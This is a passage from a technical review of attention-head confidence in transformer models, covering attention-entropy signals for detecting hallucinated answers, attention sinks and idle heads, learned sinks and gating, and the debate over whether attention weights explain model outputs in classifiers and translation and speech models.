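This measure is 0 when all the weight falls on one position and 0.5 when it is split evenly over two. It rises with the Rényi entropy of order 2. They average it over tokens and then over all heads, and predict that answers with a high average are wrong.

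The expression also gives the trace of the softmax Jacobian, the matrix that describes how much the weights change when the scores change. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that a small trace means the head has settled during training, and that wrong answers rest on attention that has not yet settled. They checked this on successive versions of OLMo-2-1B. The trace fell slightly further, by about 0.0035, for questions whose correct answers had become much more probable than for other questions. The argument does not account for heads that focus sharply on the wrong position, which also have a small trace.

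Across five models and five sets of questions, the average over heads had an AUROC of 0.736. The next-best method without training, also based on attention, reached 0.685, and the entropy of the output probabilities reached 0.646. The average over heads scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on the three Qwen3 models, but 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to guessing. That model's output probabilities scored 0.72.

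Ostmeier and colleagues do not explain the weak result for Llama, but note that it is the only model that does not write out its reasoning first. Text length may be part of the reason. Models tend to reason for longer about hard questions, and a longer text gives attention more positions to spread over. The experiments capped answers at 768 tokens and removed unfinished ones only from the training data. On medical questions, two of the Qwen3 models averaged more than 500 tokens of reasoning, so some test answers marked wrong may have been cut off. The comparison does not include length as a baseline.

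### What a trained classifier learns

When Ostmeier and colleagues trained a classifier on the separate values for each head, the AUROC rose to 0.867 on questions from the same dataset. Even Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.879 on trivia questions, so its heads evidently carry information that averaging removes.

A classifier can combine heads that are sharper on correct answers with heads that are sharper on wrong ones. Suppose one head's entropy is 0.1 lower on correct answers than on wrong ones, and another's is 0.1 higher. Their average is the same in both cases, but the difference between them changes by 0.2. A classifier's success therefore does not show that confident heads mean correct answers, because it may have learned that some heads are more confident when the answer is wrong. The learned weights also depend on the data, and on questions from other datasets the classifier did no better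 than the plain average.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used a closely related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a head's attention from an even spread over T positions:

D = log T − H

where H is the Shannon entropy. It is high when attention is sharp. A classifier on these values reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85 on trivia questions, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that combine several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on school mathematics, depending on the model. On the combined-fact questions, Mistral-7B scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The 0.70 came from another paper, and semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, so the comparison favours the classifier. On trivia, a classifier that used the model's internal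 vectors did slightly better than one that used attention, at 0.850 against 0.835.

Van Dijk found extremely concentrated attention more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, but Ostmeier and colleagues treat sharp attention as a sign of a correct answer. Both classifiers can work because neither has to assume whether concentrated attention indicates a correct or a wrong answer.

The signal was spread across many heads. When van Dijk removed the 50 most heavily weighted heads from the classifier for Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier's AUROC on trivia rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. No head was among the most useful on all four datasets. Van Dijk also reports that no head was useful in all three models, but this is less informative, because there is no reason to expect head 5 in one model to do the same thing as head 5 in another.

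Length may be a confound here too. Log T grows with the length of the text, so D rises even for a head that always puts 0.9 of its attention on one token. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36, which becomes 0.64 if shorter answers are scored as more likely to be right. That is well below the classifier's score but not negligible.

Van Dijk concludes that the signal appears mainly on factual words, since names made up 73% of the words with the most concentrated attention. That is only slightly more than their share of all the words in these short answers, about 67%.

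The strength of the signal also depends on the model. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found a clear difference in attention entropy between hallucinated and other answers in Llama-3.1-8B, but almost none in most heads of Phi-4. When Ostmeier and colleagues averaged across the heads of the same Llama model, their results were close to chance. This would make sense if hallucinated answers have higher entropy in some heads and lower entropy in others, because averaging would cancel out the differences.

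### Answers that should come from a supplied text

Sharpness is easier to interpret when the answer should come from a passage in the prompt. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured the entropy of the last token's attention in the first layer, averaged over heads. On questions with supporting text, higher entropy (less sharp attention) indicated a hallucinated answer, with an AUROC between 0.866 and 0.941 depending on the model. This did not hold on datasets without such a passage, where the model has to answer from memory.

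*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compared errors of knowledge with answers that contradict or go beyond the supplied text. Semantic entropy was best at detecting errors of knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different answer each time. It did poorly on the second kind, where the model often repeats the same wrong answer.

They built on RAUQ, a method that picks the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the previous token. When the model goes wrong, this attention tends to drop. RAUQ combines it with output probability:

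qₜ = w pₜ + (1 − w) aₜ qₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the probability of token t, aₜ is the head's weight on the previous token, and w sets the balance between them. A low q indicates uncertainty. This score is close to a positional head's confidence, but it also depends on output probability.

Hajji and colleagues also tried replacing aₜ with the average weight on all input tokens, or on all earlier tokens. With Qwen-2.5-7B and self-contradictory passages, both versions had an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.709 for the original and 0.504 for output probability alone. The researchers conclude that attention to the input helps detect this kind of error. But a head's weights sum to 1, so with 300 earlier tokens the average weight can be at most 1/300, however the attention is distributed. The attention term almost vanishes in both new versions, so most of their advantage over output probability must come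 from some other effect of the formula.

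## Confident attention to tokens that carry no information

Large language models often give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. This token is usually just a symbol that marks the beginning of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. Researchers call a token an attention sink when it receives far more attention than the information it contributes could justify. A token that receives heavy attention because it is relevant is not a sink.

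Qiu and colleagues found that a model with 15 billion parameters gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average, and 83% in one layer (cited in Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Average head confidence was therefore at least 0.467 across the model and at least 0.83 in that layer.

Other tokens can be sinks too. In BERT, many heads give more than half their attention to full stops, commas, or the symbols that mark the start of a text or the boundary between two segments. In image models, the sinks are often patches of plain background. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the sink's position varies even between similar language models. Qwen2.5-14B uses the first token, Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second, and Llama-2-7B divides the weight between two tokens.

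### Why heads use a sink

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend to something. It can keep its output small by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, as heads in translation models do with end-of-sentence tokens.

Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.01, and 0.05 on a word whose value vector has length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.0095 and the word one of length 0.05, so the word contributes about five times as much with a nineteenth of the weight. If the head raises the weight on the sink to 0.99, its confidence goes up, but the length of its total output falls from at most 0.06 to at most 0.02.

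Spreading attention thinly would not have the same effect, because an average of ordinary value vectors is usually not zero. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested this in Mistral-7B by redistributing the sink's attention weight evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the layers tested, this did more damage than removing the head's output.

The first token is a convenient sink because a language model can attend only to earlier positions, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in several models, and that setting it to exactly zero hardly affected performance. They also found that during training, this vector tended to shrink before attention moved to the first token, although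 the two changes overlapped. Su and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which heavy attention pushes the value vector towards zero, which encourages even heavier attention. They add that it is still unclear what makes the value vectors shrink.

The best evidence that the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks comes from models without it. One modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than 1. According to Su and colleagues, this reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. The rule does not make sinks inevitable, though. Rizwan and colleagues kept ordinary softmax in models of about a million parameters and removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective.

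### Heads that are idle for some tokens and active for others

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a single head on a task in which it has to switch on and off. The inputs are random vectors xᵢ, and a fixed vector g determines the correct output:

yᵢ = 0 if xᵢ · g > 0, and yᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

About half the tokens required a zero output and the head had to reproduce the rest, so a head that is always idle fails the task. For the first group, the trained head attended to a sink whose value vector had shrunk almost to nothing. For the second, a head can reproduce each token by attending only to that token. The head's confidence can therefore be close to 1 whether it copies a token or adds almost nothing.

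Fesser and colleagues also prove that a head with very concentrated attention can be idle only if the value vector it attends to is short. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on a sink, its output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The sink's contribution equals the output minus what the other tokens contribute, so its length is at most δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

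‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.06 and V = 1, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.12. High confidence alone does not show whether a head is active, but high confidence and the length of one value vector together nearly determine whether it is.

Heads in full-size language models switch on and off too. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on a head in Llama-2-7B that was idle on Wikipedia articles. Removing it there made no difference to the model's predictions, but the effect could be different on code from GitHub. In their own tests of an OLMo model, the heads with the most attention on the first token were mainly in later layers when the model answered exam questions, but many were in early layers when it answered questions about everyday physical situations. Such heads also became rarer as the text grew longer, presumably because attention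 was spread over more tokens.

Averaging over tokens hides this switching. Suppose a head is active on only 10% of tokens, where it puts 0.9 of its attention on the right word. On the other 90%, it is idle and puts 0.95 on the first token. Its average confidence is 0.945, and about 90% of that comes from tokens where it is idle. If a researcher leaves out the first token without rescaling the other weights, the score drops to at most 0.135, and the head looks diffuse even though it attends sharply when active. Measuring confidence only where the head is active would avoid both problems.

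### Finding idle heads by weight or by output

Output size is usually a better guide to idle heads than attention weight, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found on MMLU in the comparison described earlier. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical situations, first-token weight identified 10.0% of heads as safe to silence, while the best other score for each model identified 21.4%. On WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, the figures were 6.9% and 14.5%. First-token weight was especially erratic on PIQA, identifying 31.3% of heads in one Llama model and none in four other models.

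For three models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report a fairer comparison between first-token weight and one fixed alternative, the length of a head's output relative to the average in its layer. Output length identified 8.6% of heads on average, compared with 2.6% for first-token weight. First-token weight was not the best score for any of these three models, so the gap might be smaller for others. On MMLU, first-token weight was slightly better than all the alternatives for three of the 14 models.

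The two approaches also find mostly different heads. Of the roughly 10% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the smallest outputs, fewer than one in five were also in the roughly 10% with the most attention on the first token. A head can be idle without being very confident. For example, if it puts 0.48 on each of two sinks with value vectors of length 0.01, and the remaining 0.04 on a word with a value vector of length 1, the length of its output is at most 0.05. That is smaller than in the example with one sink, but the head's confidence is only 0.48.

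A program can't use output length to skip computing an idle head's output, because it has to compute the output before it can measure its length.

### What a maximum weight means with a learned sink

Some newer models let a head be idle without using a real token. GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, gives each head a learned number b and adds it to the softmax:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

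Here sⱼ is the head's score for position j. The extra term takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the head's output. Fu and colleagues show that this is the same as computing ordinary attention and multiplying the output by 1 − α_sink, where α_sink is the extra term's share of the weight.

A learned sink changes what the largest weight measures. In the example near the start, ordinary softmax turned scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With a learned sink of b = 4, the weights are 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015, and the remaining 0.831 goes to the sink. The ratios between the three token weights are unchanged, but the head's confidence has dropped from 0.665 to 0.112, which is below 1/3, the lowest confidence possible for three positions with ordinary softmax.

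A low maximum can therefore mean that the head's attention is diffuse, or that it is sharp but the head is almost inactive. The total weight on real tokens, here 0.169, shows how active the head is. Dividing the largest weight by this total gives 0.665 again and recovers the sharpness. A program that counted the learned sink as a position would report a confidence of 0.831 for a mostly inactive head.

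Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token. The attention weights still sum to 1, so confidence keeps its usual range, but confidence doesn't account for the gate. A head with a weight of 0.9 on one token and a gate of 0.02 adds only 0.018 times that token's value vector.

Rizwan and colleagues report that in the 15-billion-parameter model, gating cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. With one gate shared by all heads, the average was 30.1%, which suggests that heads need to switch off separately. A head could have very different confidence scores with and without gating, even if it performed the same function. Rizwan and colleagues did not see this effect of gating in their own models, perhaps because those models are so small.

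A built-in sink does not always replace the first token. Fu and colleagues note that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a learned sink. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tried the GPT-OSS method in a 10-billion-parameter test model. The learned sink received most of the idle attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The method did not consistently improve the model's predictions, so they left it out of their final design.

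Idle heads may also be a sign of wasted capacity. Fu and colleagues measured each head's activity as the share of its weight that did not go to the sink, or as its gate value in gated models. A few heads in each layer were much more active than the rest, and these were largely the same heads on different kinds of text. The researchers then trained models with a penalty for uneven activity. Average scores on ten tests rose for all three types of attention and all three model sizes, for instance from 45.5 to 46.8 for an ordinary model with 2 billion parameters. The gains were small, but they suggest that at least some idle heads could have learned something useful.

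### Sinks that contribute to the output

A token that attracts attention from the whole input can also carry information. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. In the first layer, the other tokens attended mainly to the selected one. The attention map looked just like an idle head's, but the selected token's value vector was as long as those of ordinary tokens.

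They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, an image model. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers often had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position. Setting the short value vectors to zero in trained image models hardly changed the final representation of the image, but setting the longer ones to zero changed it a lot.

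Even the longer vectors seem to carry little information about the image. When Fesser and colleagues replaced one with a sink vector from a different image, the final representation changed much less than when they inserted the value vector of an ordinary patch. These sinks apparently add something similar whatever the image shows, so a head can affect the output without passing on much about its input.

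In one image model, gating reduced idle sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised contributing sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Heavy attention to one token is therefore more likely to matter in a gated model, at least for images. Fesser and colleagues did not run these tests on trained language models.

### An "a" that carried information about Zambia

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model head that attended to a word that seems to carry no information but does. The researchers used their tool for viewing attention heads on Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from their company, Anthropic. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the "a" in an unrelated phrase about having "a real laugh".

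This head tends to link places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

To find out why "Ivory" attended to "a", they split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are patterns in the model's internal vectors that correspond to recognisable concepts. The largest contribution came from a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and added the Zambia feature to the vector at "a".

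When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, and the median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. Attention to "a" was therefore higher for most countries than for Zambia, as expected, but the median is so far below 0.87 that the mismatch with Zambia explains only part of the original weight.

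Replacing the country would not rule out a sink, since a head can be idle for one word and active for another. The Zambia feature is stronger evidence because it shows that relevant information at that position raised the attention score. It does not show what the head copied from "a", which depends on the value vector.

A line break can carry information in the same way. In a poem, another head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The model had marked that line break as following an "ee" sound, and the head used the match with "gleam" to help predict a new line. Su and colleagues list line breaks and words with little meaning among the tokens that often become sinks, so a researcher who excluded all such tokens would have missed both links.

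A confident head may have little effect, and a token that looks empty may hold information from elsewhere in the text. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by the size of the largest weight or the word it falls on. They have to look at what the head adds to the output, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for translation.

### One head with three jobs

Another HeadVis example shows that a single confidence score can cover several unrelated tasks. Earlier research had identified a head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that the same head also connects the parts of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also connects the parts of years, such as "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model splits into those two tokens. The head's confidence score therefore depends on which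 of these tasks comes up most often in the test text.

The head's query, key and output vectors formed a separate cluster for each job, which suggests that the head has three different behaviours rather than one general rule. But the attention maps did not fully describe these behaviours. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

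A head whose behaviour varies may still have one general job. Luger and colleagues also studied a head that earlier work had linked to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions, and found that it was active in dialogues and text classification too. Their best guess is that its general job is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

Heads with mixed roles seem to be common in Mistral-7B. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* set aside the attention on sinks and sorted the rest into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Such a head could still be very confident, since it might switch operations from token to token but put nearly all its weight on one position for each token.

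## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Suppose a translation model writes "parti" while one of its heads puts 0.9 of its attention on the English word "left". It seems natural to conclude that the model wrote "parti" because of "left". For that to be true, four conditions have to hold:

- The head puts most of its weight on the position of "left".
- The vector at that position still mainly represents "left", even though the encoder has mixed in information from other words.
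- The head's output depends mainly on that vector.
- The model's choice of "parti" depends on the head's output.

Head confidence measures only the size of the weight. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly identifies what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. "Left" is a plausible explanation for "parti" because a translator would look at that word too, but the model may have relied on something else.

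Three papers from 2019 disputed whether attention weights are faithful explanations. They mostly tested small recurrent classifiers, not translation models. Such a classifier typically reads a text, gives each word an attention weight, and predicts a label from the weighted average of the words' vectors. It has one set of weights per text, so the largest weight is the nearest equivalent of head confidence.

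### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first checked whether the words with the most attention were also the most important to the prediction. They measured importance by leaving the word out and by the gradient, which shows how much a slight change to the word's input would change the prediction. For film reviews, the rankings by attention and by gradient had an average Kendall's τ of 0.37, so they agreed on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all their tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

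These figures may understate the agreement. The reviews average 179 words, most of which hardly matter, and τ counts the order of two unimportant words as much as the order of two important ones. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that agreement could be strong for the few most important words. But noise from unimportant words is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other much better than with the attention ranking on nearly every task.

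Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained models. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Shuffling the weights among the words at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for the most different weights that would change a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found a set that gave more weight to "was" than to "waste" and produced the same score. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and 0.69 for sets with no attended words in common. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69.

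Jain and Wallace also sorted the texts by their largest attention weight, so their results can be used to test whether sharp attention shows what a prediction depends on. If it does, sharp weights should be hard to replace without changing the prediction. They were slightly harder to replace than diffuse ones, but every dataset had many texts where one word had a very large weight and quite different weights gave the same prediction. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as describing diabetes. Shuffling the weights for these notes changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few specific words determine the classification.

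A transformer head can also produce the same output from different attention weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that infinitely many sets of weights generally give the same output if a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. Suppose three positions have the one-number value vectors 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an output of 1, although the largest weight is 0.8 in the first set and 0.45 in the second. Later layers receive only the output, so this difference in confidence can't affect them.

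Sharp attention can narrow the range of other weights that would give the same output, because weights can't fall below 0. If the head puts all its weight on the position with value 0, no other weights give that output. Brunner and colleagues studied a BERT model whose value vectors have 64 entries, so the proof applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. They also computed "effective attention" by subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak of attention on the separator symbol, a common attention sink.

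A head can't produce arbitrary weights, however, because it has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof ignores this step, and finds that the size of the keys also affects whether the output determines the weights.

### Removing the most attended sentence

Moving attention to other words tests whether the prediction depends on the exact weights. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested more directly whether it depends on the most attended part of the text. Their main model computes attention over a document's sentences, usually ten or fewer. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence.

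Across four datasets of questions and reviews, the model's decision changed in 8% to 12% of documents when the most attended sentence was removed but not when a random one was. The reverse happened in about 1% to 3%. Attention therefore picks out sentences that matter more than average. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest this is because documents often repeat the relevant information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and the model can classify it from any of them.

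They also measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Even when the top sentence had 0.4 more of the attention than the random one, removing it often had little more effect than removing the random one. The difference became clear only when a single sentence had nearly all the attention. This is some evidence that sharp attention is a sign of importance, but only at that extreme.

In another test, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the decision changed. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The largest attention weights are therefore not the best available guide to what a decision depends on.

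### Training an alternative model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that weights altered after training prove little. A model learns its attention together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so there may be no single trained model that would produce them all. For one film review, Jain and Wallace's search put all the attention on one arbitrary word. Those weights would have a confidence of 1 but explain nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

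Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with attention fixed to weight all words equally. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needs attention for this task, so changing the weights should make little difference. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot from run to run, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less remarkable.

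To find alternatives that a trained model could produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model b′ to copy the predictions of the first model b while attending to different words:

L = TVD(ŷ_b′, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_b′ ‖ α_b)

TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions ŷ, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights α. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart.

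They then tested whether each model's weights were useful to a simpler model that processes every word separately. The table shows F1 scores for alternative models trained with λ = 0.001, whose weights differed from the originals by an average of 0.58 to 0.65 out of a possible 0.69.

| Task | Original model | Equal weights | Alternative model | Simple model with original weights | Simple model with alternative weights |
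|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On three of the four tasks, the alternative model was about as accurate as the original, so a trained model can predict well with very different attention weights. This supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On the diabetes task, weights this different reduced accuracy, although a model with a smaller λ reached a difference of 0.41 in attention weights without losing accuracy.

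The last two columns support Wiegreffe and Pinter. Except on the anaemia task, the original weights helped the simple model far more than the alternative weights did, so ordinary training seems to direct attention to informative words. But the alternative weights may still be faithful to the model that produced them. Its recurrent encoder can carry evidence from "waste" to the position of "was", where the classifier can use it. The attention weights would then correctly show which vector the model used, but they would mislead anyone who thought the vector represented only "was".

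### A translation model under the same tests

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tried similar changes on a recurrent German-to-English model. They altered the attention for one output word at a time, kept the earlier words unchanged, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. For example, the model produced "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar", its German equivalent. It still produced "accessible" after they removed all attention from "verfügbar" and gave the most to "alle" ("everyone").

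The table shows how often the model's choice stayed the same. Function words here include punctuation and the end-of-sentence symbol as well as words such as "the" and "of".

| Change to the attention | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different word on top | 33% | 6% |
| Spread evenly | 53% | 11% |
| Most attended word removed | 52% | 15% |
| Only the most attended word kept | 71% | 83% |
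| No attention at all | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's decisions, because 68% of function words and 21% of content words stayed the same under at least one of the first three changes. The results for content words are quite favourable to attention, though, because the most attended source word was usually both necessary and nearly sufficient. The model lost 85% of content words without that source word and kept 83% with nothing else.

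Function words depend more on the translation so far. In 94% of cases, the model still produced the end-of-sentence symbol under at least one of the changes, so a large weight at that step is almost no evidence of why the translation ended.

Moradi and colleagues did not separate sharp attention from diffuse attention, so their results don't show whether the model depends more on a word with a weight of 0.9 than on one with a weight of 0.4. Their model also has only one set of attention weights per output word. In a transformer, other heads could supply the missing information.

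### How far the encoder mixes positions

In the 2019 experiments, attention weights were a much better guide to which words mattered in models that mix little or no information between words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word by itself, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, depending on the task. Serrano and Smith compared recurrent encoders with convolutional ones, which let a word's vector draw on only two neighbours on each side, and with models that have no encoder. They had to remove fewer words to change a model's decision when the model allowed less mixing. In models without an encoder, the largest attention weights were about as good a guide as gradients, or better.

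Transformer encoders mix information across positions in every layer. Brunner and colleagues traced how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position falls with every layer but usually remains the largest, though it could still be less than half of the total. For example, if a word supplies 30% of its vector and 14 other words supply 5% each, the word is the largest contributor, but 70% of the vector comes from the other words.

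*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) studied this in speech recognisers, using French words that sound the same in the singular and plural, such as "livre" and "livres". A recogniser has to get the spelling of such a word from another word, such as "le" or "les". The researchers measured how much one word contributes to the representation of another by setting the first word's value vectors to zero and recording how much the second word's vectors changed, a method they call value zeroing.

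In encoder-only recognisers, information about "les" entered the vectors for "livres" in the middle layers, so a head that attended to those vectors could pick up information about both words. Whisper's encoder did little of this mixing, and its decoder mainly used the "les" it had already output. This may be one reason Whisper's attention can give accurate word timings, although the experiment covers only one kind of grammatical information.

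### Saliency maps for speech

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using saliency methods instead of attention to find out which inputs mattered, because saliency methods are designed for that purpose. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) uses saliency maps to test whether cross-attention shows which parts of a recording a model relies on. It studies speech recognition and speech translation with transformer decoders, which are much closer to the usual applications of head confidence than the 2019 classifiers are.

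They made the maps with a method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, had developed. It divides a spectrogram into small patches of similar energy, up to several hundred per second of sound. It then masks about half the patches at random by setting them to the recording's average energy, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change. After 20,000 such runs, the saliency of a point p in the spectrogram is

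S(p) = Σₙ rₙ mₙ(p) / Σₙ mₙ(p)

where rₙ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new probabilities in run n, and mₙ(p) is 1 if the run masks p and 0 if it doesn't. Saliency is therefore the average change over the runs that mask the point.

Suppose a recording has three patches. Masking A and B changes the output by 2.0, masking A and C by 1.8, and masking B and C by 0.2. The scores are 1.9 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.0 for C. The scores for B and C are somewhat too high because the method masked each of them once with A, but A's score is still clearly the highest.

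In separate runs, the method also masks earlier output tokens. For punctuation, the end-of-sentence symbol and the word "years", Fucci and colleagues found no concentrated area of importance in the sound. A model can often predict "years" from the number before it. Even if a head attended sharply to the sound at such a step, the sound might not explain the choice of word.

Papi and colleagues needed about 27 hours to make saliency maps for three hours of English speech. Their base model transcribed the same speech in two and a half minutes and produced its attention weights in the process. If attention weights gave the same information as saliency maps, using them would save a lot of computation.

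### How closely attention matches saliency

The base model is an English speech recogniser with 48 cross-attention heads in six decoder layers. Papi and colleagues reduced each saliency map to one value per attention frame by taking the maximum over all frequencies and the time the frame covers. They standardised the attention to limit the influence of sinks, then correlated it with saliency over all output tokens and frames.

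The best single head had a correlation of 0.52, and no head in the first two layers exceeded 0.18. Averaging the heads in a layer gave better results, reaching 0.59 in the last layer. Averaging all 48 heads gave 0.58. In two larger models, the best correlations ranged from 0.49 for Italian-to-English translation to 0.64 for English speech recognition.

Averaging may help because saliency covers all the relevant sound, while a sharp head may attend to only part of it. Suppose a word occupies 5 of 20 frames, and saliency is 1 in those frames and 0 elsewhere. If we ignore standardisation, a head that puts all its weight on one of the five frames has a correlation of 0.40 with the saliency map. If five such heads each attend to a different frame of the word, their average has a correlation of 1. A head can therefore have a low correlation even when it attends to the right place. Papi and colleagues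 did not compare sharp heads with diffuse ones, so their results don't show whether confidence would have identified the best head.

To measure the effect of mixing in the encoder, they made a second set of maps by masking the encoder's output vectors instead of the spectrogram. Cross-attention works directly on these vectors, so it can be compared with these maps without knowing what each vector represents. The correlation for the average of all heads in the base model rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Across models and tasks, the increase was between 0.03 and 0.18. The encoder evidently moves a fair amount of information between positions. But some of the increase may come from the maps themselves, since the second set has no frequency dimension and loses nothing when reduced to one value per frame.

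Even without mixing, the correlation is well below 1, perhaps because some value vectors are short, other heads carry the same information, or the decoder can already predict the next word from the text.

Papi and colleagues mistakenly interpret these correlations as percentages when they conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the input and 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, not how much of one the other contains. In the example with 20 frames, the correlation is 0.40, but 100% of the head's attention is on relevant frames and it covers 20% of them. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is 35% for a correlation of 0.59 and 57% for 0.75, but variation in saliency scores isn't relevance either.

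The deletion test is easier to interpret. It replaces the spectrogram with zeros 5% at a time, starting with the parts the map ranks as most important, and records the word error rate at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the map ranks the crucial parts first, errors rise quickly and the score is high. If the error rate rose in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the score would be 50.

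Attention scored 41.2, saliency reduced to the same resolution scored 52.9, and the full saliency map scored 91.3. Most of the gap between attention and the full map therefore comes from resolution, because attention gives no information about frequency and uses longer frames. The fair comparison is at the same resolution, where attention is worse than saliency but not useless. Even this comparison somewhat favours saliency, because the deletion test masks the spectrogram in much the same way as the method that produced the saliency map.

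### What interventions on heads add

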